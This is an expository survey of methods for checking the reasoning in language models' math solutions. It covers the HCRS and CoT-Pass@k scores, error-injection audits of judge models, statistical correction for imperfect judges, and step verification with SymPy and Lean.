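Researchers still use ReasonEval's scores. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, solutions from a new training method scored as less redundant than a rival method's on all six benchmarks, and as more valid on most. ReasonEval was trained on GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, so its accuracy on reasoning models' solutions to AIME problems needs separate testing.

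### A score that penalises early errors

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, propose the Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score (HCRS), which takes off more points the earlier the first error comes. Each of their 150 problems has a human-written skeleton, a list of 2 to 10 statements that a solution must establish. A judge, Gemini-3-Pro, compares the solution's steps with the skeleton and marks each one 1 or 0.

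For a solution with N steps and marks v₁ to v_N, the base score is

B = (10/N) × (v₁ + … + v_N).

The first penalty is for length. If the skeleton has L steps and r = |N − L|/L, then

length penalty = min(3, 4η·r·eʳ),

where η is 1.5 for a solution shorter than the skeleton and 1 otherwise. The second penalty depends on t, the position of the first wrong step:

early-error penalty = 5 × (1 − H(t − 1)/H_max).

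H is the cumulative hazard, a quantity from survival analysis. The hazard at a step is the chance that the first error occurs there, given no earlier error, and H is the sum of these chances. The researchers estimated it from the solutions of 14 models. H(0) is 0, so an error in step 1 carries the full 5-point penalty. The penalty is smaller for later errors and zero after step 25. The final score is B minus both penalties, or 0 if that is negative.

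Suppose the skeleton has five steps. For the third row, assume that H(4)/H_max is 0.4:

| Solution | Base | Length penalty | Early-error penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, all valid | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 steps, only step 1 wrong | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 steps, only step 5 wrong | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 steps, all valid | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 steps, only step 1 wrong | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

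The length penalty reaches its limit once a solution is about 47% longer than the skeleton. A sound argument therefore loses three points if the model writes it in ten small steps instead of five large ones. The penalty for an early error is also the same whether it ruins the argument or has no effect on it. A late error can invalidate a proof just as much as an early one, for example if the last step claims without justification that there are no other solutions.

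These features make the paper's count of lucky guesses hard to interpret. Of 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less, and the researchers call these reasoning failures. The count could include solutions with a harmless slip at the start and miss guesses at the end of a sound calculation, which could score well above 3.

Human marks give the penalties only modest support. The researchers removed the skeletons and compared the judge's scores with those of three annotators. Adding the penalties raised the correlation from 0.637 to 0.642. For a small process reward model trained on the judge's verdicts, it rose from 0.604 to 0.633. Some improvement was likely, because the annotators' marking scheme also deducted points for early errors and the researchers had chosen the penalty settings to agree with human preferences.

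The skeletons seem to have made agreement worse. The judge scored 0.436 with the skeletons and 0.608 with only the problem and the correct answer, on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues suggest that the skeletons made the judge less willing to accept valid methods that differed from them.

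## Scoring models by answers with an approved chain

CoT-Pass@k modifies Pass@k by counting a solution only if its answer is correct and a judge model approves its chain of thought. Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), during a dispute over whether rewarding models for correct answers improves their reasoning. The score depends heavily on the judge. In September 2026, an audit found that three judges approved solutions edited to include a wrong number in the middle about as often as they approved the originals.

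### How the score works

Suppose a model writes n solutions to a problem, c of them reach the correct answer, and the judge approves d of those c. CoT-Pass@k uses the same estimator as Pass@k, with d in place of c:

CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k).

For example, suppose two of four solutions have the correct answer and the judge approves one of those two. Of the six possible pairs of solutions, one contains no correct answer, so Pass@2 is 5/6. Three pairs leave out the approved solution, so CoT-Pass@2 is 1/2.

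The ratio d/c is the share of correct answers that have approved chains, and here it is also 1/2. If the judge were perfect, this ratio would equal one minus the false positive rate.

When k equals n, a problem counts as solved if the judge approves the chain behind at least one correct answer. Wrong approvals therefore matter more as k grows. Suppose a model guesses the right answer in 20 of its 1,024 solutions, and the judge has a 10% chance of approving each flawed chain, independently of the others. The chance that the judge approves at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

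The original judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. It received the problem and the whole solution, but not the reference answer. Its instructions were to look for calculation, logical and conceptual errors, as well as omissions, even if the final answer was correct, and to end with a yes or a no.

Wen and colleagues had the judge read each solution three times and combined the verdicts in three ways. The percentages below are an illustration. They assume that each reading approves 95% of sound solutions and 40% of flawed ones, independently of the other readings:

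| Rule | When the solution passes | Sound solutions passed | Flawed solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | At least one reading approves | over 99.9% | 78% |
| Majority | More readings approve than reject | 99% | 35% |
| All | All three readings approve | 86% | 6% |

The all rule approves the fewest flawed solutions but rejects more of the sound ones. In practice, repeated reading removes fewer wrong approvals than the table indicates, because a judge often misses the same flaw each time.

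### Before and after reinforcement learning

The dispute began with Pass@k at large values of k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k increased. Yue and colleagues suggested that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning and that training only makes it find them sooner.

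Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were guesses. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. Pass@k showed the same pattern as before. But the trained model had a clearly higher CoT-Pass@k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

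They concluded that rewarding correct answers encourages correct reasoning and extends what the model can do instead of only making it faster. The evidence comes mainly from the two AIME contests. On MATH-500 and the American Mathematics Competitions, the base model could solve the problems with valid reasoning given enough attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

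In the 2026 conference version, Wen and colleagues added a comparison that further limits the conclusion. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, before and after reinforcement learning. On AIME, reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt score but produced no clear gap at large k, even in CoT-Pass@k. They suspect the model had already learned most of the reasoning that answer rewards could teach.

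Some of the rejected solutions support their suspicion about guesses. One AIME 2024 problem concerns rhombuses ABCD with vertices on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and diagonals that cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for all of them. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus is a square with diagonals of length a, placed the point (a/2, a/2) on the hyperbola, and got a² = 480, which is the correct answer. The judge rejected the solution because a rhombus need not be a square. The model also misplaced the corner, which should be a/2 from the origin, while (a/2, a/2) is a/√2 away. With the corner in the right place, it would have got 960.

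The judge also rejected the base model's solution to the AIME 2025 heptagon problem. The model added areas of 468/17, 312/5, 144 and 288 and gave the total as 588, the correct answer, although the four numbers add up to about 522. This wrong sum is the clearest sign that the model had not calculated its answer. The judge was right to reject the solution, but its published objections concern how the model chose the heights and bases of its triangles and do not mention the sum.

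Sometimes the judge noticed a missing argument too. Asked for the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6), the model tried x = 1 and y = −1, got 1/4, and declared this the maximum. The judge objected that one point proves nothing about the others. (A proof takes one line, since x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4x and y⁴ + 3 ≥ −4y.)

Wen and colleagues checked the judge by hand, concentrating on problems where Pass@k was slightly above zero and CoT-Pass@k was zero. The judge had rejected the reasoning behind every correct answer to these problems, so the check was a good way to find sound solutions it had wrongly rejected, but it could not find flawed solutions it had wrongly approved. If the trained model's errors are harder to spot than the base model's, wrong approvals could exaggerate the gap between the two models.

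In a test that relied less on the judge, they also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on chains from different stages of the reinforcement learning and measured its final-answer accuracy on AIME. Chains from later stages produced better models, and chains from the fully trained model brought the base model nearly to that model's Pass@1. The improvement appeared even when the researchers used only chains in which the judge had found errors. Later chains were evidently more useful for training, but this does not establish that they were valid.

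### Why rewarding answers might improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem and gives each solution a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely.

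The main assumption is that sound chains give right answers more often than flawed ones. Let sound chains succeed with probability α and flawed ones with probability β, where α > β. If p is the share of sound chains and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

sound chains: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed chains: −p(α − β)/σ.

Suppose 30% of the chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the correct answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20%. The average reward is 0.41 and σ is about 0.49, so the average advantage is about +1.0 for sound chains and −0.4 for flawed ones. Training therefore shifts the model towards sound chains, even though the chains themselves are never checked.

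This holds only on average, because every chain that reaches the right answer gets the same advantage (here +1.2), whether it is sound or flawed. If the answer is easy to guess, β is close to α and the preference for sound chains nearly disappears. If the model has learned something false that happens to lead to right answers, β can exceed α, and training then reinforces the error. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way.

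The learning signal also disappears once every solution in a group has the correct answer, because all the rewards are then equal. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model reached this point on most of the training problems they tracked after about 400 steps. The median share of correct answers with approved chains was still only about 0.7, and answer rewards alone could not raise it further. The theorem applies only to the problems used in training, so evidence of improvement on new problems has to come from experiments such as the AIME comparison.

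### Planting errors in correct solutions

CoT-Pass@k adds little to Pass@k if the judge cannot tell sound chains from flawed ones. One way to test the judge is error injection, which means editing a correct solution to introduce a known error and checking whether the judge detects it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) reports such a test, using the metric's original prompt and three readings per solution.

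They used five sets of problems: AIME 2026 in English, its translations into Portuguese and Turkish, the first stage of the 2026 Turkish olympiad, and questions from Portuguese school exams. Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, solved the problems in thinking mode. From each model's correct answers to each set, the researchers drew 72 solutions at random, which gives 720 in all. A program then made four edited copies of every solution:

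- A changed number. The program replaces one number between 40% and 70% of the way through the solution, leaving the final answer correct. It never picks a number that appears in the problem or the answer.
- A truncated chain. The program deletes the last quarter of the chain and puts the correct final answer back at the end.
- A wrong final answer. The program changes only the final answer.
- A consistent wrong answer. The program replaces the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere it appears in the chain.

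Each wrong number resembled the correct one, for example by being off by one or two or having two digits swapped. No language model wrote the edits, so the researchers knew exactly what each copy contained.

The judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Qwen3.6 for short) and the metric's own 8-billion-parameter judge. These are their acceptance rates under the majority rule:

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | The metric's own judge |
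|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Changed number mid-chain | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Truncated chain | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Consistent wrong answer | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing the number had no measurable effect on any of the judges. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a difference from the unedited solutions of more than 1.5 points for V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, and of more than 5 points for the metric's own judge. Truncation lowered scores by only 3 to 8 points, although it removed a quarter of the chain and left a visible break.

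In the last two rows, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted a wrong answer more often when it was consistent with its chain than when only the final answer was wrong. A judge that checked every step should accept the consistent error no more often, because it makes more of the mathematics wrong. These two judges evidently detect when the answer disagrees with the chain, and a consistent error removes that disagreement.

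They also respond to more than agreement between chain and answer, since V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of the consistent wrong answers. It may have noticed a calculation that no longer worked, or it may have solved the problem itself and compared answers. The size of the error also mattered, as Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of consistent wrong answers within 1% of the correct value but only 26% of those more than double it.

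The metric's own judge, by contrast, accepted most wrong answers and did slightly worse on the inconsistent ones than on the consistent ones. Taşaltı and colleagues did not analyse its written critiques, so the reason is unclear.

Changing the voting rule did not help detect the mid-chain errors. Under the all rule, the metric's own judge accepted 36% of the unedited solutions, 42% of those with a changed number, and 67% of the truncated ones. About a sixth of its readings ended without a verdict, which the all rule treats as a rejection. Truncated solutions may have been accepted more often because shorter texts produced fewer missing verdicts.

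### How serious the planted errors were

In practice, the judge for CoT-Pass@k is given only solutions with correct answers, so only the rows for the changed number and the truncated chain are relevant to the score. These are also the edits that a lenient reader could most easily forgive.

On the competition problems, the median solution was between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens long, so the edited text evidently included the models' thinking phase. A single changed number may be in a side calculation, or the model may restate the correct value a few lines later. The steps that follow still use the original number, so the change looks like a typo. Wang and colleagues' annotators could have ignored it, but the solution would fail under Guo and colleagues' rule.

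Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. They argue that the consistent wrong answer avoids this problem because that edit certainly damages the argument. The results for this edit show that consistency can sway two of the judges. But the edited solution's final answer is wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often these judges would approve a correct answer with a bad argument.

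Solutions to the exam questions were much shorter, with a median of 3,700 tokens, and all three judges accepted at least 99% of the unedited ones. The changed number still made no measurable difference to their verdicts, so length alone can't explain why the judges missed it.

The audit also does not establish how well the judges catch the cruder errors of older models. The false assumption about the rhombus is much easier to spot than one wrong digit in a long calculation, and the metric's own judge caught it. Wen and colleagues' comparison could be right if most of the base model's lucky answers came from errors this easy to spot. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published a reply to the audit.

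### A smaller gap with newer models

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judge affects the score. They compared four earlier solvers, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, with six newer ones from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem in the four competition sets, with thinking turned off if it had that setting. Qwen3.6 judged the solutions with correct answers.

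| | Earlier solvers | Newer solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a correct answer | 7% | 38% |
| Correct answers with an approved chain | 61.6% | 94.8% |
| Pass@1 minus CoT-Pass@1 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Pass@64 minus CoT-Pass@64 | 19.7 points | 4.1 points |

The first row follows from the published counts. The Qwen3.5 base models are an exception to the rule about thinking because they ran with their default setting, in which they think before answering.

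At k = 1, the gap is the share of all solutions that are correct but not approved. Of the earlier solvers' solutions, 7% were correct, and the judge rejected 38.4% of those, so the gap is 2.7%. Of the newer solvers' solutions, 38% were correct, and the judge rejected 5.2% of those, so the gap is 2.0%. The gaps are similar even though the judge rejected a much larger share of the earlier solvers' correct answers.

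At k = 64, much of the fall from 19.7 to 4.1 points comes from newer solvers having more correct answers per problem, which gives them more chances to get one solution approved. When an earlier solver got a problem right at all, it usually did so in eight or fewer of its 64 attempts, and the judge often rejected all of those solutions. The newer solvers often had more than 32 correct answers to a problem, and in that range the judge rejected all of them in only 1 of 287 cases.

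That is only part of the explanation. For problems with only one or two correct answers, the judge approved 23% of the earlier solvers' correct answers and 66% of the newer solvers'. The newer chains may be sounder, or the judge may find their flaws harder to detect. Acceptance rates cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The audit also compares whole model families, so it does not isolate a cause.

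The choice of judge made little difference to the overall result. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the gaps were 19.9 and 4.4 points. Four judges, including the metric's own, agreed to within two points on the earlier solvers. Wen and colleagues had also supported their choice of judge by citing its agreement with larger models, but judges can agree because they overlook the same flaws.

The newer solvers in the audit have at most 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models. But it does undermine using CoT-Pass@64 to compare small current models, because a four-point gap barely changes their ranking, and a small gap is weak evidence of good reasoning if the judge misses subtle errors.

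### Token limits

Developers cap the number of tokens a model can write, and a solver that reaches the cap before answering gets no credit. In the audit, the cap affected scores much more than the judge did. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, turning on thinking lowered the average Pass@64 of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B on the English AIME from 91.7% to 40.0%. About 87% of their solutions reached the cap. On the Turkish translation of the same problems, Pass@64 fell only from 88.3% to 85.0%, because the models wrote shorter chains.

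Raising the token limit on the English problems to 65,536 increased both Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 to 96.7%. The two scores were equal in all 16 combinations of model, problem set and token limit that the researchers tried.

Judges can run out of tokens too. Suppose that a judge reads a solution three times, approves it once, rejects it once, and runs out of tokens before reaching a third verdict. The solution has no majority and does not count, though it would have counted if the third reading had ended in approval. Unfinished readings can therefore widen the gap between Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k even if the judge found no error in those readings.

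Gemma 4 hit the limit in 33% to 54% of its readings of the Qwen3.5 models' thinking-mode solutions to the competition problems. Across the newer solvers in thinking mode, the average gap on the same solutions was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6. When Taşaltı and colleagues counted Gemma 4's unfinished readings as approvals, 93% of its gap disappeared. That figure is an upper bound on the effect of unfinished readings, because some of them would have ended in rejection.

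The same adjustment left at least 15.2 points of the 19.7-point gap measured with Qwen3.6 for the earlier solvers. Token limits therefore do not explain most of this gap, though they can account for much of the smaller gap for newer solvers.

Longer limits also use more tokens. Reading one correct solution three times took 10,000 to 24,000 output tokens, and judging nearly doubled the output needed for an ordinary Pass@k evaluation. The researchers recommend reporting Pass@k beside CoT-Pass@k, with more than one token limit and with thinking both on and off. They also recommend publishing how the judge responds to planted errors, a test that requires only a few hundred solutions.

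### Stronger judges and other kinds of flaw

The audit included no flagship model as a judge. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested several as judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They took correct solutions to grade-school and MATH problems and introduced four kinds of flaw without changing the answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument. Judges graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

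Claude Fable 5 did best, giving full marks to only 17% of the flawed solutions. GPT-5 gave full marks to 48%, and the older o1 to 75%. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions. They mostly recognised circular arguments but did poorly when a step was missing.

The flagship results are better than the audit's, but the flaws were also larger, and some are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution surrounds its answer of 20 trucks with invented principles, but it also states that 20 is the number that adds up to 60 with its double. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks for that sentence. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure because the solution asserts the number without deriving it, though a reader could fairly treat the sentence as a check that 20 works.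 Human graders were close to chance on missing steps, which suggests that people also disagree about how much a solution may leave out.

Their strongest evidence that the answer influences the verdict comes from four open-weight models. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. This reversed 51% to 87% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Replacing only the model's internal activations at the answer with those from the wrong answer had a similar effect. In their written evaluations, judges often solved the problem themselves and then accepted the solution because the answers matched. This method works well for grading answers but not for CoT-Pass@k, where every solution that reaches the judge has the right answer.

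Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, found that judges can also be too strict. They took 450 solutions from the Lightman group's dataset in which humans had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one middle step so that it no longer followed. When o4-mini was given a whole solution and asked to find the first faulty step, it reported an error in 94% of the edited solutions, but also in 40% of the originals. GPT-4.1 reported errors in 89% of the edited solutions and 55% of the originals. The prompt may have encouraged false alarms by asking for the location of an error.

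The judges raised far fewer false alarms when they saw only one step and the steps before it. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 11% of the original steps and caught 83% of the faulty ones. The judges again had trouble detecting missing steps. After the researchers deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution, the three judges still gave average scores of about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

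If a judge's error rates are known, one can estimate the true share of sound solutions from the share it approves. Let q be the true share among solutions with correct answers. The judge accepts sound chains at rate s and flawed ones at rate f. Its total approval rate is then

approval = s × q + f × (1 − q).

The first term is the contribution of the sound chains and the second that of the flawed ones. Solving for q gives

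sound share = (approval − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the judge approves 95% of sound chains (s = 0.95), 40% of flawed chains (f = 0.40) and 80% of the chains behind correct answers overall. The share of correct answers with sound chains is then (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. The 80% approval rate is higher than this because the judge approved many flawed chains.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from judge models. It is useful only if s is clearly larger than f. If they are equal, the approval rate is s whatever the value of q. For example, a judge that accepts 93% of both sound and flawed chains will approve 93% of any collection. The formula then becomes 0/0, and collecting more verdicts from that judge does not help estimate q.

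The studies with planted flaws give very different values of s − f. All the figures below are for solutions whose final answer the researchers left unchanged:

| Judge and planted flaw | s | f | s − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, changed number | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| The metric's own judge, changed number | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4.1, rewritten step in a whole solution | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
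| o4-mini, rewritten step in a whole solution | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Claude Fable 5, four kinds of flaw | at least 0.91 | 0.17 | at least 0.74 |

The formula can give absurd results when a judge accepts unedited and altered solutions at nearly the same rate. In the audit, Qwen3.6 accepted 97.8% of unedited solutions, 98.2% of those with a changed number, and 94.8% of the newer solvers' correct answers. The formula then gives (0.948 − 0.982)/(0.978 − 0.982), or a sound share of 850%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a judge that compares peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. This avoids an impossible number but does not make the judge more informative.

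Even with a good judge, the result depends on which flaws are used to estimate f. In the worked example, raising f from 0.40 to 0.50 lowers the sound share from 73% to 67%, and lowering it to 0.30 raises the share to 77%. A judge may catch most circular arguments but miss most gaps, so f depends on how common each flaw is in the solver's own work. Planted errors can show that a judge is unreliable, but natural errors are better for estimating the f used in the correction.

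Finding natural errors requires mathematicians. Suppose they label 200 randomly chosen solutions with correct answers and find 145 sound and 55 flawed, and the judge reads another 1,000. If s, f and the approval rate are the same as in the example, their combined uncertainty gives a 95% confidence interval for the sound share of about nine percentage points either way. The 200 human labels alone would give about six points either way, so adding the judge in this way makes the estimate less precise here. Both intervals would be wider if many solutions came from the same problem.

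The correction becomes worthwhile if researchers can measure s and f once and reuse them for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this requires s and f to stay the same across different models' solutions. That is doubtful when one model's solution treats a rhombus as a square and another's contains a small slip in a 20,000-token calculation. The paper also considers starting from the human labels and using the judge's verdicts only to reduce random error, which is safer when the judge is weak.

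The formula also cannot be applied directly to CoT-Pass@k for k above 1. Multiplying Pass@1 by the corrected share gives a corrected CoT-Pass@1, but at larger k the score depends on how the sound solutions are distributed among problems. For example, if half of a model's correct answers are sound, the overall approval rate does not show whether every solved problem has a sound solution or only half of them do.

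## Checking steps with computer algebra and proof assistants

Computer algebra systems such as SymPy can check a step by exact calculation, and proof assistants such as Lean can check a formal proof of it, whereas a judge model gives an opinion. Neither tool can process ordinary prose, so a language model first has to translate each step, and many of the failures come from the translation. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined both tools with GPT-5.4 to find the first wrong step in each of 350 olympiad-style proofs, or to confirm that there was none. The combined system was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone, but used about 137 times as many tokens.

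### What each tool certifies

SymPy can evaluate numbers exactly, rearrange expressions and solve equations. It would have caught the false sum of areas behind one answer to the heptagon problem. FaithSieve uses SymPy only for claims that contain only numbers. It marks 1² + 2² = 7 as refuted, but gives no verdict on "x² + 7 ≥ 7 for all x" because the claim contains a variable.

SymPy can handle variables too, but its simplifications may not hold for every value. For example, it reduces (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, although the original expression has no value at x = 1. A solution that divides by zero could therefore pass the check.

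A true equation doesn't show that the method was valid. 16/64 equals 1/4, so SymPy would approve a step that gets there by cancelling the sixes. Substituting an answer back into an equation also can't reveal missing answers. If a solution to x² = 9 gives only x = 3, the substitution succeeds and −3 goes unnoticed. The SymPy verifier in *Grading the Graders* (2026) has a separate check for completeness, but the system built around it solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. The system's score depended mostly on how it had split each problem into parts.

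Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. Its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every inference in a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated premises, but the kernel does not check whether those premises are true of the original problem.

Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research, determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To test a step, one gives it the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If these cannot all hold, the conclusion follows from the premises. The system in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) writes each step as a list of premises and a conclusion, then lets a language model call SymPy or Z3 to check it.

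### One step in Lean

The logarithm problem from the DAG-MATH example asks for how many integers k from −300 to 300 exactly one real x satisfies 2 log(x − 1) = log k. Step 6 of the solution concludes that (x − 1)² = k. Checking this step takes four stages:

1. Collect the premises. The recorded parent is step 1, the equation itself. The equation makes sense only if both logarithms exist, so x > 1 and k > 0, which are steps 4 and 5.
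2. Translate the premises and the conclusion into a formal statement.
3. Search for a proof. A prover, usually a language model trained on Lean, writes an attempt. If Lean reports an error, the prover tries again until it succeeds or runs out of time.
4. Read the result.

The formal statement could look like this:

```lean
theorem step6 (x k : ℝ)
    (h1 : 2 * Real.log (x - 1) = Real.log k)
    (h4 : x > 1)
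    (h5 : k > 0) :
    (x - 1) ^ 2 = k := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces x and k as real numbers. The next three lines, labelled h1, h4 and h5, are the premises, and the line after them is the conclusion. The word "sorry" stands in for the proof, so Lean can check the grammar of the statement before anyone has proved it. The proof is short. Since x − 1 is positive, 2 log(x − 1) equals log((x − 1)²), and two positive numbers with the same logarithm are equal.

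A written solution would not normally repeat that x > 1 and k > 0, but in Lean both premises are essential. Mathlib defines the logarithm for every real number. The logarithm of 0 is 0, and a negative number has the same logarithm as its absolute value. Without h5, x = 2 and k = −1 satisfy the other premises but not the conclusion. Without h4, x = 1 and k = 1 do the same. A translator that copied only the recorded parent would turn a sound step into a false statement.

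### Proved, refuted or undecided

If the prover succeeds and the translation is faithful, the conclusion follows from the premises. The conclusion can still be false if one of those premises is a false earlier step.

To refute a step, the prover has to prove the opposite or find a counterexample. In one solution that FaithSieve checked, a model had correctly derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, but concluded that a = 4/3. Lean verified a proof that a cannot be 4/3 under these conditions. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5. (Wang and colleagues give it as 4/5 in their explanation, a slip that does not affect the Lean proof.)

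If the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the step may be false, the translation may be poor, or the prover may be too weak. The tutoring system in *LeanTutor* (2026) attributes many Lean errors to the student, though a bad translation can also cause them. FaithSieve instead records an unresolved step as inconclusive.

A failed proof is weak evidence that a step is wrong. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built *Safe*, which tries to prove each step but never to refute one. Of the steps it proved, 56.7% came from solutions with correct final answers, compared with 40.4% of the steps it translated but could not prove. Rejecting every solution with an unproved step would also discard most of the sound solutions, because false alarms add up over the steps, as they do with judge models.

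### When Lean proves a different claim

Zhang and colleagues point out that using Lean on problems with a final answer requires someone to formalise the problem first, which takes experts considerable effort. Most step checkers leave this work to a language model, which can get it wrong in ways that are hard to see. This is a natural translation of the whole logarithm problem with its correct answer, 300:

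```lean
theorem answer :
    {k : ℤ | -300 ≤ k ∧ k ≤ 300 ∧
      ∃! x : ℝ, 2 * Real.log (x - 1) = Real.log k}.ncard = 300 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∃! means "there is exactly one", and ncard counts the members of the set. The statement is false, even though it looks like a copy of the problem. Because of Mathlib's convention for logarithms, both 1 + √k and 1 − √k solve the equation, which also has several solutions when k is zero or negative. No k gives exactly one solution, so the count is 0. A prover could therefore certify the wrong answer, 0, and refute the right one. Adding the conditions x > 1 and k > 0 fixes the statement.

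A translator can also add a premise that makes the claim easier, weaken the conclusion, or write contradictory premises, from which anything can be proved. *Sage* (2026) identifies another error, in which the answer leaks into the statement. Lean's compiler detects none of these errors because it checks only whether the statement is well formed.

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of one system's translations compiled, but a judge model accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Based on human labels, translation errors accounted for 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap, so the judge had also rejected some good translations. The smallest gap among the eight systems tested was 1.3 points. For two models newer than the judge, a review found only 4 of the judge's 54 rejections to be translation errors, so the judge may now make more errors than the translators it grades.

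*SHADOWBENCH* (2026) and *FormalRx* (2026) survey the ways of testing a translation:

| Test | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Compile the statement | Accepts well-formed statements of the wrong claim |
| Prove it equivalent to a trusted formal version | Can reject correct statements with a different formulation, and a newly written step has no trusted version |
| Translate it back into ordinary language and compare | Can hide differences in definitions |
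| Ask a judge model | Gives a verdict that may itself be wrong |
| Ask a mathematician who knows Lean | Is reliable but too slow for large numbers of steps |

The logarithm example shows why translating back may not help. The formal equation translates back to 2 log(x − 1) = log k, which matches the original.

FaithSieve uses a judge model that compares the formal statement with the original step in parts. It rates how well the statement preserves each premise, from 0 to 1, and takes the average, P. It does the same for the conclusion, C. A third score, H, averages five ratings, including whether the implication runs in the right direction. The faithfulness score is then

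√(P × C) × H.

If a translation of step 6 kept the equation but dropped both positivity conditions, P would be 1/3. With perfect marks for the rest, the score would be about 0.58. The score reflects the omission only if the judge treats the missing conditions as important.

Two experts reviewed 135 translated statements that had been through this filter. It had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones, so filtering raised the share of faithful statements only from 85% to 89%. Yet when Wang and colleagues loosened the filter, the system's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below that of GPT-5.4 alone. It is unclear why a filter that accepts most unfaithful translations makes so much difference.

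Trying to prove a statement can reveal that it was translated incorrectly into formal language. *M2F* (2026) describes an error in a benchmark's formal statement that GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models had missed. The researchers found it by examining where proof attempts failed.

### When the prover fills the gap

Even with a faithful translation, a strong prover can hide a gap in the solution. The solution that gives 17 as the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| never proves that 17 is an upper bound. In Lean, this step would become the claim that |a| + |b| + |c| ≤ 17 whenever |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The claim is true and has a short proof, so a good prover would supply the missing argument and mark the step as proved. A prover that could solve the whole problem might even approve a solution that consists only of the answer.

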